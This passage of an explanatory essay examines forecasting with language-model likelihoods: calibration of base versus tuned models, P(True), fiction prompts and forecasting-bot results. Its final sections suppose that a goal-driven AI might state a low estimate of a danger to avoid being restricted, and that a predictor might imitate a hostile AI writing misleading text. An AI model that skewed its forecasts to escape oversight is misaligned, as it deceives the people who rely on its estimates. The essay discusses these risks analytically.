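If later training causes these faults, base models should be better calibrated than the assistants built from them. Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied base models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), but they also ran a quick experiment on a model further trained to be helpful and harmless. It looked very miscalibrated, which did not surprise them because this kind of training concentrates a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward.

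Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. This divides every log-probability by 2.5 and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to one, so two answers at 95% and 5% move to 76% and 24%. The same setting worked across the tests, which suggests that training had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier training might do damage that changing the temperature could not repair.

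OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same pattern in a much more capable model. The pretrained version was highly calibrated, and later training reduced its calibration.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the fullest recent comparison, using base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They put four-option exam questions from 57 subjects to each model and read the probabilities of the letters A to D. They tested the tuned versions twice, once with the same plain text that the base versions saw and once in the chat format that assistants normally use. These are the averages over the six models. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right:

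| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Tuning made the models slightly more accurate but tripled their calibration error. Most of the increase came from the training itself, and the chat format added a little. The increase varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma model.

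Forecasting by generating articles and counting outcomes requires a model to produce each outcome in proportion to its probability. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a simpler version of this skill. It gave models a target distribution, collected 200 answers, and measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. A model that should pick two options equally often but picks one 74% of the time has a distance of 0.24.

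The distance grew at every stage of OLMo-2's later training, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after training on problems with checkable solutions. The base models were unreliable too, and all of them failed when the target had five options. So a forecaster who counts generated articles should use a base model, but should not assume that the counts match its probabilities exactly. The test differs from article generation, where nobody tells the model what the proportions should be.

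### Why a base model should be calibrated at all

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that also shows how far the result extends to headlines. Suppose that whenever a base model puts a total of 70% probability on answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the total to 60% in all such cases would reduce the average loss, from 0.696 to 0.673 nats if there are only two possible meanings. Pretraining reduces that loss, so it should already have made such a simple improvement.

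The argument holds only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to answer "Paris". It writes one token at a time, so it needs that estimate to lower the probability of every "Paris" answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted good calibration for base models that answer straight away, but made no such prediction for models trained on rewards or models that reason at length first.

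They checked this in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions. For each question they collected 50 answers at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were almost always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Assistants were often overconfident. Within one family built on Mistral-7B, the version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained on preferences did not. A lightly tuned model is therefore a tolerable substitute when a developer has not released the base version, although the OLMo-2 figures suggest that even light tuning harms calibration somewhat.

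For a headline forecast, the argument applies to the share of articles that report a strike, which is 68% in the port example, and not to the 30% chance of a strike. It also covers only text like the training text. News from after the cutoff is a different kind of text, and training would never have penalized a model for being systematically wrong about it.

Later training does not have to harm calibration. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained a model to forecast using rules such as the Brier score as the reward. On questions held back from training, every trained version had a lower Brier score and a lower calibration error than the starting model. The trained versions also gave many more low probabilities, which suggests the starting model had given them too rarely. Ordinary assistant training damages calibration because it rewards something other than accurate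 probabilities, but developers can get accurate probabilities by rewarding them. The advantage of base models may therefore shrink as more developers train for forecasting.

### Reading the probability of the answer

Instead of asking for a percentage or scoring news text, one can ask the model a question and read the probability it assigns to a reply. This takes less compute than scoring news text. Sempere used the tokens "Yes" and "No" in an early version. A common variant, called P(True), shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the word "true".

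Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared P(True) with stated percentages on the same exam questions, asking about all four options in turn. The averages over the six models are Brier scores:

| Version | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.162 | 0.342 |
| Tuned, chat format | 0.297 | 0.547 |

Answering 25% every time would score 0.1875. Only the base models' P(True) did better than that, and their stated percentages did worse. Base models have had little training in expressing their own uncertainty as a number, so a forecaster using one should not ask it for a percentage.

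The order was the opposite for an assistant model on forecasting questions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a better Brier score when it stated a probability (0.157) than with P(True) (0.265). But the two methods ranked the questions about equally well. In pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, the event that happened received the higher probability 65.5% of the time with stated probabilities and 65.6% of the time with P(True).

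The difference was in how extreme the numbers were. P(True) was on the wrong side of 50% for 27.4% of the questions. If every value had been exactly 0 or 1, the Brier score would have equalled that error rate, 0.274. The actual score was 0.265, so the tuned model put nearly all its probability on either "True" or "False", whatever the question. A recalibration curve improved the Brier score of the stated forecasts from 0.157 to 0.139. It would probably improve P(True) much more, because the ranking is intact and only the scale is wrong.

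Earlier evidence on tuned models also favoured stated probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after they corrected the token probabilities with the best single temperature. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse on every model they tested, but those models were mostly much smaller. They also asked about the wrong options, which exposes overconfidence that testing only the top answer would miss. A forecaster using an assistant therefore has to try both methods. The only direct comparison on base models favours token probabilities for all six models.

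*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* compared the two approaches on 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item. Each model gave a forecast before and after seeing the item. The study compared the change with how the human crowd's forecast had moved, and did not score forecasts against outcomes. Stated confidence agreed with the direction of the crowd's move more often in all six models, but by less than one percentage point in each. Both approaches did badly, matching the crowd's direction at most 35% of the time when there were only three possible directions: up, down or unchanged.

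That study is weak evidence about yes/no tokens because its token-based measure averaged the probabilities of every token in the written answer, including formulaic ones. For example, if "Yes" had a probability of 0.60 in a ten-token answer and the other nine tokens had 0.99 each, the average would be 0.95, which is almost useless for estimating the event's probability. The models labeled "base" in the study were also instruction-trained.

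Soru and Marshall used token probabilities differently, to average over all the percentages that GPT-4o might have stated. The weighted standard deviation of these percentages also gives a measure of uncertainty. It is 13 points for the answers of 70% and 40% that averaged 62.5% in the earlier example. The model never scores news text, so the wording and reporting factors don't affect the estimate. But their method has the same faults as verbal elicitation, since a model that hedges will hedge in all its candidate answers.

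Their 0.05 improvement in score over plain GPT-4o is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from 72 events. If the difference on a single event typically varies by 0.25, the standard error is 0.03, and the improvement could plausibly be luck. They also found that the system underestimated forecasts about climate change and overestimated those about energy. A single calibration curve for all topics cannot remove these errors.

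### Stories set in the future

Pham and Cunningham avoided the direct question in another way, by having an assistant model write the Oscars as fiction. GPT-4 named Will Smith as Best Actor in 19% of its direct answers and 97% of its scenes, and Jessica Chastain as Best Actress in 13% of its direct answers and 42% of its scenes.

Much of the first gain came from ending refusals. Only 26 of the direct answers named a single actor, but 19 of those (73%) named Smith. The fictional scenes helped more with Best Actress, roughly doubling the share for the winner, Chastain, from about 22% of the direct answers that named one person. The results may also have been in GPT-4's training data, which *GPT-4 Technical Report* says included some text from after September 2021.

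The effect on economic forecasts depended heavily on who was speaking in the story. When an unnamed economics professor recited monthly inflation figures to students, few of GPT-4's figures were close to the true ones. When Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, gave them in a speech, they were on average comparable with a survey of consumers' expectations, but further from actual inflation. Telling the model that Russia had invaded Ukraine made Powell's figures lower and less accurate, although actual inflation rose. A forecaster choosing a newspaper for the header has as little to guide the choice as Pham and Cunningham had in choosing between the professor and Powell.

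Lu's trial had the advantage of hundreds of resolved questions. It gave 12 assistants summaries of up to 30 recent news articles on each question, then asked for a probability directly or through the scripted conversation between two forecasters. The prompt insisted that these experts were never wrong, because otherwise the model sometimes wrote a scene in which they regretted a bad prediction. Here are some of the Brier scores on the main set of 334 questions:

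| Model | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

The story was worse for 11 of the 12 models, and the one improvement, for Qwen3-235B, was well within the margin of error. On another 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news on the day each opened, the story was worse for 10 of the 12.

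The two studies are compatible if fiction helps mainly when a direct question gets no answer. Lu's models answered nearly all the direct questions, so the story could elicit few additional answers, and it brought in the conventions of drama. Placing a model after the event does not by itself improve its forecasts, so the case for the headline method has to rest on base models' calibration. Neither study used a base model.

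### What a forecaster gives up

Assistants now forecast far better than in those early tests, and most of the improvement comes from abilities that scoring a headline does not use. Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests between forecasting programs (bots) and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

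ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), gave a similar result in July 2026. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though the comparison relies on forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, discards anything outdated or irrelevant, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers in its autumn 2025 tournament and found that when everyone uses leading models, these added steps make a much larger difference.

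Even simpler setups do well. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scored forecasts of 1,367 events, the leading commercial models had Brier scores similar to a prediction market's and were better calibrated. Lu writes in the abstract that models still trail experts badly, but the experts' score of 0.0225 is a median over questions. Their mean score was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered, and o3's was 0.135 on the full set. Because the two sets of questions differ, this does not show that o3 was better, but it removes the evidence of a large gap.

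A forecaster who uses likelihoods can do some of what these systems do by placing real news articles, with their true dates, above the scored headline. Lu similarly put news summaries in the prompt, and the tests on new names and neuroscience abstracts suggest that such background helps. Someone still has to choose the articles, and an article that quotes a union leader predicting a strike will change the headline's likelihood partly because it is evidence about the strike and partly because it makes the headline's wording more familiar.

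Step-by-step reasoning is harder to replace. A model that scores "Port workers begin strike" can weigh the dispute's history, the mediator's record and the union's finances only in the computation behind a few tokens. In the study of forecast updating, when forecasts were measured by stated confidence, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason matched the direction of the crowd's move 35% of the time, against 26% for the ordinary version. Letting a base model reason before it answers would lose the calibration that made it attractive. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on mathematics when they did this. The most common answer was nearly always right, but it received far fewer than all the votes.

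The method also gives no reasons for its forecast, whereas an assistant gives reasons that a reader can dispute, such as a base rate taken from the wrong decade. The best substitute is to remove background items one at a time and score the headlines again, which shows how much each item affected the estimate but not whether it should have. If removing a report that talks had collapsed lowers the estimated probability of a strike from 42% to 30%, that report had raised the estimate by 12 percentage points.

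### Whether a predictor is safer than an agent

Another reason to get forecasts from a system that only predicts text is that it has no goals for its answer to serve. An AI system that pursues goals might state whatever forecast serves them, such as a low estimate of a danger that would lead people to restrict it. This argument matters most for systems far more capable than today's, and it is a large part of the appeal of *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Headline scoring limits the model's role more than most uses of a predictor do, because the forecaster writes all the words and the model returns only numbers.

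A published forecast can also change what it forecasts. If a widely read system put the chance of a bank run at 70%, depositors might withdraw their money. Rewarding a system for accurate forecasts of events it could influence would encourage forecasts that come true because they were published. Ordinary pretraining doesn't create this incentive, because the training text was already written when the model learned to predict it.

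The method's weakness, as Hubinger and colleagues explain, is that a predictor imitates whoever probably wrote the text. As AI systems write more of what people read, a later dateline makes an AI author more likely. This is mostly harmless, because a newspaper that uses AI to write about a strike still reports the strike, and only the wording factor changes. But a good predictor may give some weight to futures in which a hostile AI writes text to mislead readers, and it would then predict the misleading text. This risk grows with later datelines, so short horizons are safer.

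For scored headlines, deceptive articles can shift the estimate only by a limited amount. Suppose a share *w* of the model's weight, among articles on the question, is on deceptive ones, and the honest articles give the event a probability *p*. The estimate must then lie between (1 − *w*)*p* and (1 − *w*)*p* + *w*. If *w* is 5% and *p* is 30%, the estimate is between 28.5% and 33.5%, so the error is smaller than the errors from wording. If *p* is 1%, the estimate could be as high as about 6%. The method is therefore most vulnerable to deception on rare disasters, where a safety-minded forecaster would most want it to be reliable.

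Generating whole articles removes this protection, because someone who reads 200 of them to count strikes is exposed to the text itself, and persuasive text can do harm that a number can't. The argument also assumes that pretraining produces only a predictor, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as an open question for very capable models. The safety advantage is mostly theoretical for present-day forecasting, because the models used are not capable enough for either danger to be serious.

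### When the method is worth using

For a single question about next month, a good search-based system is the better choice for a forecaster who has access to one. Likelihoods are more useful for studying the model itself. For example, a modern assistant can't show what the newspapers of 1930 implied about the following decade, because its training data covers that decade. Turning a historical base model into an assistant also usually means training it on example answers, which can introduce modern knowledge or habits of caution. Scoring headlines requires no such training, and a researcher can score the same pair on models with successive yearly cutoffs to see when the odds changed.

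A forecaster can also use likelihoods to check an assistant's stated probability. A single sentence frame typically gives odds that are wrong by a factor of nearly three, so small disagreements are not meaningful. If the assistant says 30% and the likelihoods give 45%, the odds differ by a factor of 1.9. If the likelihoods gave 75%, the factor would be 7, and the forecaster would have reason to look for a refused premise, a hedge or an unusual headline.

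Averaging the two forecasts may help, and the less correlated their errors are, the more it helps. Suppose each forecast typically misses the true probability by 15 points, which adds 0.0225 to its expected Brier score. If the errors were independent, the average would add only 0.011. If they had a correlation of 0.6, which is plausible if both models learned from much the same text, it would add 0.018. These figures assume that the forecaster has recalibrated the likelihoods, because averaging in a reading of 68% for an event whose true probability is 30% would make the forecast worse.

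The method works best for events that newspapers or official tables report whatever the outcome. Many of these events recur often enough to supply the resolved cases needed for recalibration. The method is also fast when there are many similar events to forecast. Once a forecaster has a tested pair of headlines for a central bank's decision, scoring it for forty central banks takes seconds, while a search-based system would have to investigate each bank separately.
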